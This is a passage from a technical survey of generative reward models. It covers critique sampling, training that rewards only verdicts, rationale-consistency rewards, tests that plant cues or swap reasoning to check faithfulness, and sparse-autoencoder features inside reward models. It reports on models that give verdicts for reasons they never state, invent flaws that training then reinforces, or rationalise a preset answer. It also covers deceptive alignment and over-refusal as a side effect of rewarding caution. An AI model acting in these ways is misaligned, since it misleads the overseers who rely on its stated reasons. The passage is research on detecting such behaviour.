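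DeepSeek-GRM benefits more from extra samples. It adds up the scores from all samples, which also makes ties less likely. Two answers that both receive a 7 in one critique might total 30 and 28 after four. The overall result rises from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32.

The starting score of 67.9 is low because sampling involves some randomness. The same model scores 69.9 with a single critique when it always picks the most probable next token, and 32 samples improve on that score by 1.1 points instead of 3.1. Without the principles, eight samples score only 68.0, so extra computation doesn't make up for missing criteria. Longer reasoning doesn't either, at least without the right training. On 300 RewardBench questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had gone through only the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training.

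The last row of the table adds a filter, which the developers call a meta reward model. It reads each critique, estimates whether the resulting ranking is correct, and keeps the half it rates highest. This adds another 1.8 points. However, the filter is itself a scalar model, which returns a number without an explanation.

Sampling thus makes the score more accurate but the explanation harder to use. Instead of one critique to read, a developer who samples 32 and applies the filter has a reward that adds up the scores from 16 critiques. Each may apply different principles, and nothing explains why the other 16 were left out. The verdict-token method has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues show an algebra solution with an error that their verifier scored 0.438 on average. The critique they print finds the error, but with an average that high, other samples must have accepted the solution,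 so the printed critique alone gives too favourable an impression of the verifier.

### What critiques cost

A scalar model reads the prompt and answer once and can process all their tokens in parallel. A generative model does the same, then writes its critique one token at a time. If the prompt and answer together have 500 tokens and the critique has 300, the computation per answer rises by a factor of about 1.6, but the delay grows much more because the critique's tokens must be generated in sequence. With 32 critiques of that length, the model processes 10,100 tokens, about 20 times as many as the scalar model, even if it reads the prompt and answer only once.

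In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score every answer the policy writes. If critiques are about as long as answers and the reward model writes 32 for each answer, it writes 32 times as much text as the policy. DeepSeek-GRM avoids some of this writing by scoring several answers in one critique. Pairwise models are less efficient, since eight answers to one prompt form 28 pairs. Developers who don't want to compare every pair need another method to turn a few comparisons into scores.

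Zhang and colleagues report that on competition mathematics, their verifier matched the scalar verifier's result with 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions, or five instead of 32. At 32 critiques per solution, however, their verifier had to write 160 critiques, while the scalar verifier needed only 32 quick readings, so the saving is in the number of solutions and not in total computation.

Similarly, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM with 32 samples roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter version with one sample on RewardBench. The larger model, DeepSeek-V3, activates only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so if the critiques are equally long, 32 samples from the small model take about 23 times as much computation as one from the large model. But the small model needs far less memory, and its samples can run in parallel, so it may still be more practical.

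### Rewarding only the verdict

Preference datasets record which answer people chose but seldom why. A program can easily check a reward model's verdict against that choice, while checking its critique takes a person or another model. Rewarding only the final answer had also worked well for training models to solve mathematical problems, so developers of generative reward models likewise rewarded only the verdict.

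*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) explains why the analogy is weak. A mathematical problem usually has so many possible answers that a model rarely reaches the right one through bad reasoning. A comparison of two responses has only two possible outcomes, so a worthless critique will lead to the right one about half the time.

GRPO rewards a worthless critique as much as a good one if both end in the right verdict. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of one pair of answers, and five end in the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each of the five gets an advantage of $(1-0.625)/0.48 \approx 0.77$, and each of the other three gets about −1.29. Training raises the probability of every token in the five successful critiques, using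 the same advantage of 0.77 for each token. If the model invented a factual error in the rejected answer in two of those critiques, training reinforces that false claim too.

The verdict also becomes less informative as the model improves. A group in which all eight verdicts are right has no effect on training, however much the critiques differ in quality, just as a rubric criterion has no effect when every answer meets it. If the samples were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would get all eight verdicts right in 43% of groups.

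Training on larger sets of answers, as DeepSeek-GRM does, makes lucky guesses rarer but still rewards only the ranking. Imitation trains the model on the text of the critique, but that text may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that Ankner and colleagues did not filter their critiques for correctness. The filter Zhang and colleagues use checks only the verdict, not individual claims. Critiques written with the correct answer as a hint are especially doubtful because the model may be justifying a conclusion it was given, a kind of rationalisation that Leike and colleagues warned about in 2018.

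*ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human labels. It rewards the model for writing critiques that resemble its other critiques of the same answers, on the theory that agreement indicates a reliable judgement. The developers report improvements on all four models they tested, which had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Rewarding dissimilar critiques made the results worse, and rewarding confidence in individual tokens led to uniform and overconfident text. But critiques can agree because they share a mistake, and this reward would reinforce that mistake.

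### The models of 2026

Much recent work aims to supervise the critique as well as the verdict, usually with a small number of human-written critiques. *MM-RLHF* (2025) did this earlier for a model that handles images, using critiques expanded from annotators' notes as training input to the model's scalar head.

The newest example is *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in October. They trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. They report better results than six alternatives built on the same base models, including GRPO with a verdict-only reward and the January method of Wang and colleagues at Alibaba. The comparison covered seven benchmarks, among them RewardBench 2 and tests of creative writing. At the time of writing, these are the developers' own results.

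Such comparisons keep the base model fixed, so they are good evidence about training methods but not about which reward model is strongest overall. Li and colleagues list well-known public models only for reference, since those differ in size and data. *EnGRICH* therefore does not show that a critique-writing model has overtaken the single-score model that led RewardBench 2 in 2025.

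## Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A generative reward model can choose the right answer and give the reasons a person would have given, but have chosen for other reasons. Developers can check the verdict against a preference label, but to check the written reasons against people's, they need a record of why people preferred one answer. To check whether the written reasons caused the verdict, they have to change something, such as the critique or an irrelevant detail in the prompt, and see whether the verdict changes. Most research so far has focused on agreement with labels or with people's reasons, which cannot replace this last check.

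### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a group led by Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often models give the same reasons as people. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their preferences, and sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas, including code and general conversation. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into atomic reasons, each making one concrete point, and leave out generic remarks. They kept comparisons with three to seven atomic reasons.

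The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists, in a procedure called MetaJudge. It gives each pairing of a human reason $i$ with a model reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1, with 0 for reasons that are too vague to locate in the answer. Rationale consistency is the best total that a one-to-one matching $\pi$ can reach, divided by the number of human reasons $|R_h|$ and averaged over all $N$ comparisons:

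$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_h^{(n)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}^{(n)} .$$

Without the one-to-one rule, a single broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" could count for several human reasons.

In one comparison, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. The expert preferred answer B and made four points. Answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and made three of these points, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but scored 0. Its reasons were B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. It did not criticise A for being too long. (Three of A's four ads do exceed 100 characters,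 though only if the hashtags count.)

The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 chose the right answer about equally often, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Replacing the model that does the matching hardly changed the scores. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

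A score of 0.4 is less bad than it looks. The team limited models to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so a model compared against seven human reasons can score at most 0.71. Two people who agree on a verdict may also have different reasons for it. But the measure is lenient in counting only how many of the human reasons the model found, so adding two invented reasons to three good ones doesn't lower the score.

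### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The team then trained reward models with GRPO on the product of two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k).$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches a human reason, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the model matches two of them. If the matches come first and third in its list, the rationale reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If they come fourth and fifth, it is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 \approx 0.16$. The reward is therefore higher when the model lists the expert's reasons first.

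The model can still learn from the product, unlike from a verdict-only reward, when every critique in a group reaches the right verdict, because critiques with better reasons score higher. But the formula has to include the verdict, because when the team rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that did not fit its own reasoning.

Training with the product raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the product raised it only from 24% to 25%, and verdict-only training lowered it to 17%. The product therefore prevented a decline in both areas, but most of its improvement did not carry over to new material and new annotators.

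Verdict-only training also increased the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%, according to labels from the model DeepSeek-R1. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%.

Accuracy also improved. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 87.1% on RM-Bench, a test whose answers differ subtly, compared with 84.9% after verdict-only training. On JudgeBench, which requires more reasoning, it reached 82.0% compared with 75.7%. The team used both reward models to train policies from the same starting point. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy trained with the combined-reward model scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the other. On the hard technical prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

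Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons, but the term usually refers to a system that behaves well during training so that its developers will not change its goals. The o3-mini example shows a shallow judgement but no sign of such a strategy. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether a written reason is reliable, but hardly any about Hubinger's worry that a reward model might pursue goals of its own.

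### Making a few human critiques go further

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose January paper explained why rewarding only the verdict reinforces worthless critiques, also measured how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model.

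To detect flawed critiques automatically, they compared several methods on 49 hand-labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's core arguments with those of a human critique. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

Their training method uses this comparison to reward critiques. A critique gets 0 if its verdict is wrong and 1 if it is right, plus a bonus if the verdict is right and the core arguments overlap enough with the human critique. For data without human critiques, a second network called MetaRM learns to predict the bonus. It keeps learning during training because an earlier, fixed version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus, which the team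 attributes to conflicting reward signals.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the critique bonus. (The paper gives 64.8%, but that averages only six of the seven.) The effect on policies was larger. Four language models compared answers from two trained policies on Arena-Hard v2. On average, they preferred the policy trained with human feedback on critiques in 52% of cases and the other in 39%. That policy's answers were shorter, so a preference for length does not explain the result.

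The October system EnGRICH keeps more of what a human critique contains. Li and colleagues train a helper model, MetaCritic, to write a list of the key points that a good critique of two particular answers should cover. A second part of MetaCritic then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points under these labels, the critique's quality is

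$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

For a critique that matches three of five points, $q$ is 0.75 if it leaves out the other two and 0.60 if it gets both wrong, so an error lowers $q$ more than an omission does. As in the January method, only critiques with the right verdict receive this bonus.

The developers also use the labels when every sampled critique ends in the wrong verdict. They show the reward model the key points and what it missed, without revealing the right answer, and have it try again. If the new verdict is right, they add the attempt to the training data. On pairs without human critiques, they train the part that writes the key points so that critiques with right verdicts score higher than those with wrong ones.

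The comparison in their paper is also an outside check on the earlier approaches. These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict and rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| January method with MetaRM | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Only EnGRICH clearly beats verdict-only training in this comparison. The rationale-consistency method was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, not the other 48,000. The January method didn't have this limitation, yet its gain nearly vanished. As with CLoud, a competitor's version of a method may not be the best one, but the benefit of rewarding critiques is less certain than each group's own results suggest.

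The critiques improved more clearly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 17% of right verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 26% when the developers removed only the critique reward. Training a policy with the EnGRICH reward model also raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with a verdict-only reward model lowered it slightly, to 83.7%.

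*Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no human critiques. It scores each critique on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict. It then uses these scores to choose training examples, even when all the verdicts are correct.

### Why agreement does not show the cause

All these methods reward the content of the critique, but none tests whether the verdict depends on it. For example, if a reward model biased toward longer answers is trained to reproduce expert reasons, it could learn to write that the longer answer names the product and keeps to the limit, and both statements could be true. The model would earn the full reward whenever the longer answer was also the better one, even if length had decided the verdict.

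A low consistency score can mislead in the other direction. o3-mini may really have chosen B because of the emoji and the heading. If so, its stated reasons were poor but accurate, and a reward for expert-like reasons would train the model to stop mentioning the emoji and heading. A developer looking for hidden biases would then lose a useful clue.

An explanation can fail at two points, because the answers influence the critique and the critique influences the verdict. Let $v$ be the verdict, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answers and $c$ the critique. If

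$$p_\theta(v \mid x, y, c) \approx p_\theta(v \mid x, y, c')$$

for any other critique $c'$, the critique is decoration, however well it matches an expert's. If the verdict does follow the critique, the critique may still have been shaped by something it never mentions. Researchers can test for an unmentioned influence by planting one in the prompt, and they can test for decoration by replacing the written reasoning.

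### Planting a cue

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of answers and asked six language models to pick the better one. A label might state that one answer dates from 1950 and the other from 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels, leaving the answers unchanged, and measured how far the judge's choices moved. They also counted how often its explanation referred to the label. They used 100 pairs of factual answers from the dataset ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. These are some of the results:

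| Judge | Label | Material | Shift in choices (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

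If a label affects a judge's choices in 30% of cases, a judge that reports its reasons accurately should score above 0% but below 100% in the last column. The ethnicity result shows the opposite mismatch, since the written reasons often mention a label that barely affected the choices.

The prompt in this experiment asks for the choice first and the explanation second. Since a language model writes from left to right, the explanations could not have influenced the choices. Most generative reward models write the critique first, so the results do not transfer directly to them. The six judges are also general-purpose models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, rather than trained reward models.

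Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a way to make the order matter. Their judges compared summaries with true, false or meaningless labels for the kind of system that wrote them. The labels changed both the rankings and the explanations. The researchers also measured how much an explanation changed when a false label left the verdict the same, since there was then no change in the verdict to explain.

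In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source text. It can't change these notes when it later scores each summary from them, and the scores determine the ranking. Tapwal and colleagues report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to the labels. The method ties the verdict more closely to the notes, much as explicit aggregation does for rubrics, but a label can still influence which notes the judge writes.

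Failure to mention a cue is also weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. For example, the label "expert" might lead a judge to read an answer more generously and praise its detail, and that praise might then decide the verdict. The critique would be incomplete, but it would still have contributed to the verdict. Counting mentions is error-prone too. In that paper, a language model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real.

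### Replacing the reasoning

There is some evidence that reward models use the critiques they receive. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) found that good critiques made a reward model more accurate, while critiques from a weak model could make it less accurate than having none. Because this comparison is between separately trained models, it shows that critiques matter on average, but not what decided any one score. But the DeepSeek team observed that CLoud's scores hardly changed while its critiques varied widely.

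*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment. Its reward model reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers changed one criterion in the instructions, recorded the resulting reasoning, and inserted it into an evaluation that still had the original instructions. Over 398 pairs, this moved the preference by an average of 2.75 in log-odds towards the answer that the changed criterion favoured, enough to turn an even preference into about 94% for that answer. Changing the instructions as well moved it by 4.58. The reasoning therefore carried a large part of the effect, but a person cannot read the vectors to learn what the reasons were.

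Another experiment, in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), found that a fact-checking model can both rationalise a verdict and depend on the reasons it writes. The model can fill in text in any order. When the researchers set a wrong verdict in advance and let the model write the justification, 44% of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the right one. In most other cases, the model defended the wrong verdict with bad logic or invented facts. Yet when the researchers kept those corrupted justifications in place and let the model fill in the verdict, the verdict depended strongly on them. When neither is set in advance, the model settles on a verdict early, writes reasons for it, and then relies on those reasons.

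The largest test of this kind for reasoning models in general is *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026). It has 7,186 problems in seven areas, from mathematics to legal decisions, each paired with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers place the argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count only cases where the argument contradicts the model's original conclusion.

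Suppose a model normally reasons that two and a half hours are 150 minutes, and the planted argument leads to 130. If the model continues the argument and answers 130, the output counts as faithful, although it is wrong. If it continues to argue for 130 but then answers 150, the output counts as unfaithful, because the reasoning does not explain the answer. Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because of such unexplained breaks. Faithfulness ranged from 73% for Qwen3-32B to 26% for Magistral-Small, and was lowest in code and mathematics.

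The strict definition inflates this figure. A model that openly points out the planted mistake and returns to 150 also fails, because the argument changed neither its reasoning nor its answer. However, Han and colleagues found that this lack of influence caused fewer failures than inconsistency did.

RFEval found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the share of faithful outputs in two model families, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. The rewards in that training mainly concern format and the final answer, much like the verdict-only rewards for generative reward models. The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was close to zero once the researchers had accounted for differences between models and tasks. Trained reward models may behave the same way, but this is an inference because RFEval does not test any.

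### What an auditor can do with imperfect reasons

A written reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict, as long as someone can check it against the answer. If a critique claims that an ad exceeds 100 characters, an auditor can count them. The auditor has reason to doubt the verdict if the claim is false, and may discover a missed flaw if it is true. Critiques can also help improve answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise computer code using only the critiques. The revised code passed a set of tests 87% of the time with critiques from their reward model, compared with 82% with critiques from a verdict-only model. The same reward model had picked the answers to revise in both cases, so selection does not explain the difference.

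The benefit is smaller when the auditor wants to know what the reward model responds to. A suspicious reason, such as praise for emoji, is worth following up. Finding no suspicious reasons proves little, since GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the dates that had influenced its choices. Correcting a stated reason that had no influence on the scores won't change them.

A reason can be tested as a prediction. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that language models gave for denying requests, and tested whether changing exactly the facts they named would get the request approved. Three language models asked to rate whether the reasons were correct gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of the explanations, but their ratings barely separated explanations that worked from those that didn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). When the models were asked instead whether acting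 on the explanation would work, the best reached an AUROC of 0.97, but the weakest reached only 0.67.

An auditor can also test directly whether a reward model's written reasons are the real ones. If a critique lists a missing product name as the reason for a low score, the auditor can add the name and score the answer again. If the score stays the same, the missing name did not cause the low score, or at least not by itself. Because sampled critiques vary, the auditor needs to score the answer several times before and after the change.

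## Sparse features inside reward models

A reward model's written critique can leave out whatever decided the score, so some researchers examine the model's internal activations instead. This is closer to Hubinger's 2020 proposal that people give feedback on a reward model's internal behaviour. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

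### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a vector of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a single meaning. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this as polysemanticity, where one neuron is active in several unrelated contexts. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap.

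The autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, it computes the strengths $z$ of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $d$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. An older version keeps all values but adds a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ to the loss, which pushes most of them towards zero.

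A toy autoencoder has two activations, three features and $K=1$. The feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $b$ is zero. For $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the three strengths before TopK are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK keeps only the third, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) is exactly (1.2, 1.6). With only the first two features, the autoencoder would need both to reconstruct $x$.

The loss favors accurate reconstruction from few features, but it has no term for what the features mean. To find out what a feature means, researchers run the model on many texts, collect passages where the feature is active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

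Early attempts to find sparse features in reward models used small or weak models. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used models with 70 and 410 million parameters in *early experiments in reward model interpretation*. *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* reports limitations including inconsistent preference data and a reward model that did not separate chosen from rejected answers very well.

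### SARM: a reward built from features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the features part of the reward model, which they call SARM. (Their group, at the University of Science and Technology of China, is different from the two Zhang groups in earlier sections.)

They first trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using about a billion tokens of general web text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features for the content of a passage and not for single words. Next they discarded every layer above the middle one, along with the autoencoder's decoder, and attached a linear scoring head to the features. Finally they trained this model on about 80,000 preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is

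$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the last token of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM needs no attribute ratings.

Llama-3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features, or 65,536, and keeps 3/64 of 4,096, which is 192. These are five of the features that the paper presents, with shortened versions of GPT-4o's descriptions:

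| Feature | Description | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| 5500 | General advice | +0.00076 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive language | −0.00083 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The features push the reward in the directions a developer would hope for. For example, if an answer activates the ethics feature with a strength of 200, the feature adds 0.14 to the reward.

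### How readable a sum of 192 terms is

To learn why one answer beat another, an auditor may have to compare 192 terms for each answer, which could involve up to 384 different features. Reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take about an hour for a single pair. The work would be much quicker if a few large terms made up most of the sum, but the paper gives no figures on this. If all terms were equally large, the top ten would account for about 5% of the total. In the reruns by Wang and colleagues, removing one SARM feature rarely changed a verdict, even on the examples where that feature was strongest, which suggests that the sum is spread over many features.

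An auditor will also find some features without descriptions, because GPT-4o could describe only those that were active somewhere in the test data, and certain features almost never activate.

The sum could be shorter, though. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features from 48 to 240 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Cutting the explanation to a third of its length, from the standard 144 features to 48, lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 62.5 to 62.0.

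### Accuracy

The SARM version built from Llama-3 8B has 4.3 billion parameters because it keeps only half the layers. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model from the developers of SARM's preference data, scored 71.8. Much of that lead comes from the "ties" category, one of six, where SARM scored 79.6 and Skywork 71.7. SARM scored slightly lower than Skywork on safety and factuality.

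Zhang and colleagues describe 73.6 as the best overall score among open and closed models, but it is the best only among the models in their table. Malik and colleagues had already reported higher scores for other models, including two with attribute heads. SARM is therefore evidence that a reward made of sparse features can be about as accurate as an ordinary one of similar size. The comparison can't show whether the features make a reward model better, because it lacks an ordinary scoring head attached to the same middle layer and trained in the same way.

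### Changing the reward through one weight

Because the reward is a sum, a developer can edit it by hand. Multiplying the weight of feature $i$ by a constant $c$ changes an answer's reward by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, which is zero if the feature is inactive. In the example above, doubling the weight of the ethics feature would raise the answer's reward by 0.14.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a single safety feature. They picked the feature whose activity best distinguished chosen from rejected answers to RM-Bench's safety questions, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose visibly. The distribution of all other scores, including those for bad answers to the same safety questions, hardly changed.

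An edit of this kind necessarily changes scores wherever the feature is active. The more informative result is that a feature selected on one dataset was active on the right answers in another, which is a good sign. But the paper shows the shift in scores only as a graph. It does not report how many verdicts changed, or whether the edited model began to favour refusals of harmless requests, the usual side effect of rewarding caution.

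### A frozen encoder on moving layers

SARM's design has a weak point in the last stage of training. The encoder is frozen, but the layers beneath it are still being trained, so the encoder no longer receives the activations it was trained to decompose.

The direction of the change is predictable. While the set of active features stays the same, the reward's gradient with respect to the activations is

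$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} w_i\, e_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder's row for feature $i$. Training pushes the activations of chosen answers along this direction and those of rejected answers against it, whatever the text is about. Suppose a poem activates the programming feature slightly, and labellers chose the poem. One way to lower the loss is to change the lower layers so that good poems activate the programming feature more. The reward becomes more accurate, while the feature loses its single meaning. Training no longer includes the reconstruction loss, so nothing pulls the activations back.

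One of the paper's experiments suggests that the lower layers can adapt a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, above the 66.5 they list for ArmoRM. They do not say whether the random encoder was also frozen. If it was, the lower layers learned to send useful signals through features that had no meaning.

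This objection has two good replies. GPT-4o described the features after training, using passages that activated the finished model, so the descriptions are not out of date. Training also lasted only about 470 steps at a low learning rate, so the drift may be small. But drift removes the original reason to expect each feature to have one meaning. A developer could measure drift by keeping the decoder and checking whether it still reconstructs the activations, or by comparing the passages that activate each feature before and after training. The paper reports neither check.

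The problem disappears if the layers below the features stay fixed while a reward head is trained on those features. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a single reward head on sparse features of Gemma-2-9b-it. Four of its ten most prominent features for truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct. Another solution is to fit the autoencoder after the reward model has been trained.

### SAFER: from features to better data

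Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with SARM's, took that second route in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs, then fitted an autoencoder to activations three quarters of the way up the trained network. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. The features only describe what one layer contains, and the reward model still computes its score in the usual opaque way.

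To find features related to safety, the team added up each feature's activity over all chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and all rejected answers ($h_i^-$) and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 900 and 300, and $C = 400$, gets 0.375. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 that got the top rating.

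The team uses these 32 features to give every preference pair a safety score. For each answer, the team adds the activity of features typical of chosen answers, subtracts the activity of those typical of rejected ones, and divides by the answer's length. The pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. A high score means that the label provides a clear training signal for safety, while a low score suggests that the label may be wrong.

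To test whether the score finds the pairs that matter, the researchers sabotaged their own data. They reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. With 5% of labels reversed, the 3-billion-parameter model scored as follows on two parts of RewardBench:

| How the team chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
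| By the reward model's own scores | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By SAFER's safety score | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Only SAFER's choice of labels to reverse damaged safety and left chat intact. On the smaller model, the team also had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs directly. Reversing 5% of labels based on those scores barely lowered safety (from 92.3 to 91.9) but cut chat to 76.8. So the features contain information about the training data that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not.

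The constructive use brought smaller gains. Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the small model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. RewardBench has 740 safety questions, so the gains are about 14 and 12 more right answers, not far above what chance could produce. Deleting more pairs did not help further.

Neither experiment shows that the reward model uses these features, since a feature can mark important pairs without affecting any score. Shi and colleagues tested this directly for one feature, number 3389, which GPT-4o associated with refusing to do harm. They multiplied its activity by five while the reward model scored 20 pairs about safety and 20 ordinary chat pairs. Scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen answer's score rose from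 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected answer's score did not change. This multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by 3.4 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, the result is evidence that it affects scores, though the test was small.

### WIMHF: features of the preference data

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), studies preference data rather than the internals of a reward model. They convert each of the two answers in a pair into a vector with a general text-embedding model from OpenAI, subtract one vector from the other, and train an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, so a person can read the full list in a few minutes. Four of them are active for an average pair.

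A logistic regression then relates the features to people's choices:

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in length. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit just because longer answers tend to win.

The team applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, answers that refuse the request win 31 percentage points less often, and answers with headings and lists win 19 points more often. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, annotators had the opposite preference on harmful requests, and answers that complied with violent or illegal ones won 14 points less often. Developers who mix these datasets are therefore training on contradictory labels.

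Across the datasets, 32 features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The features' gain over chance (0.5) was about two thirds of the reward model's.

Movva and colleagues also checked the features against annotators' written explanations of their choices, which were available in one dataset and which the autoencoder never saw. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

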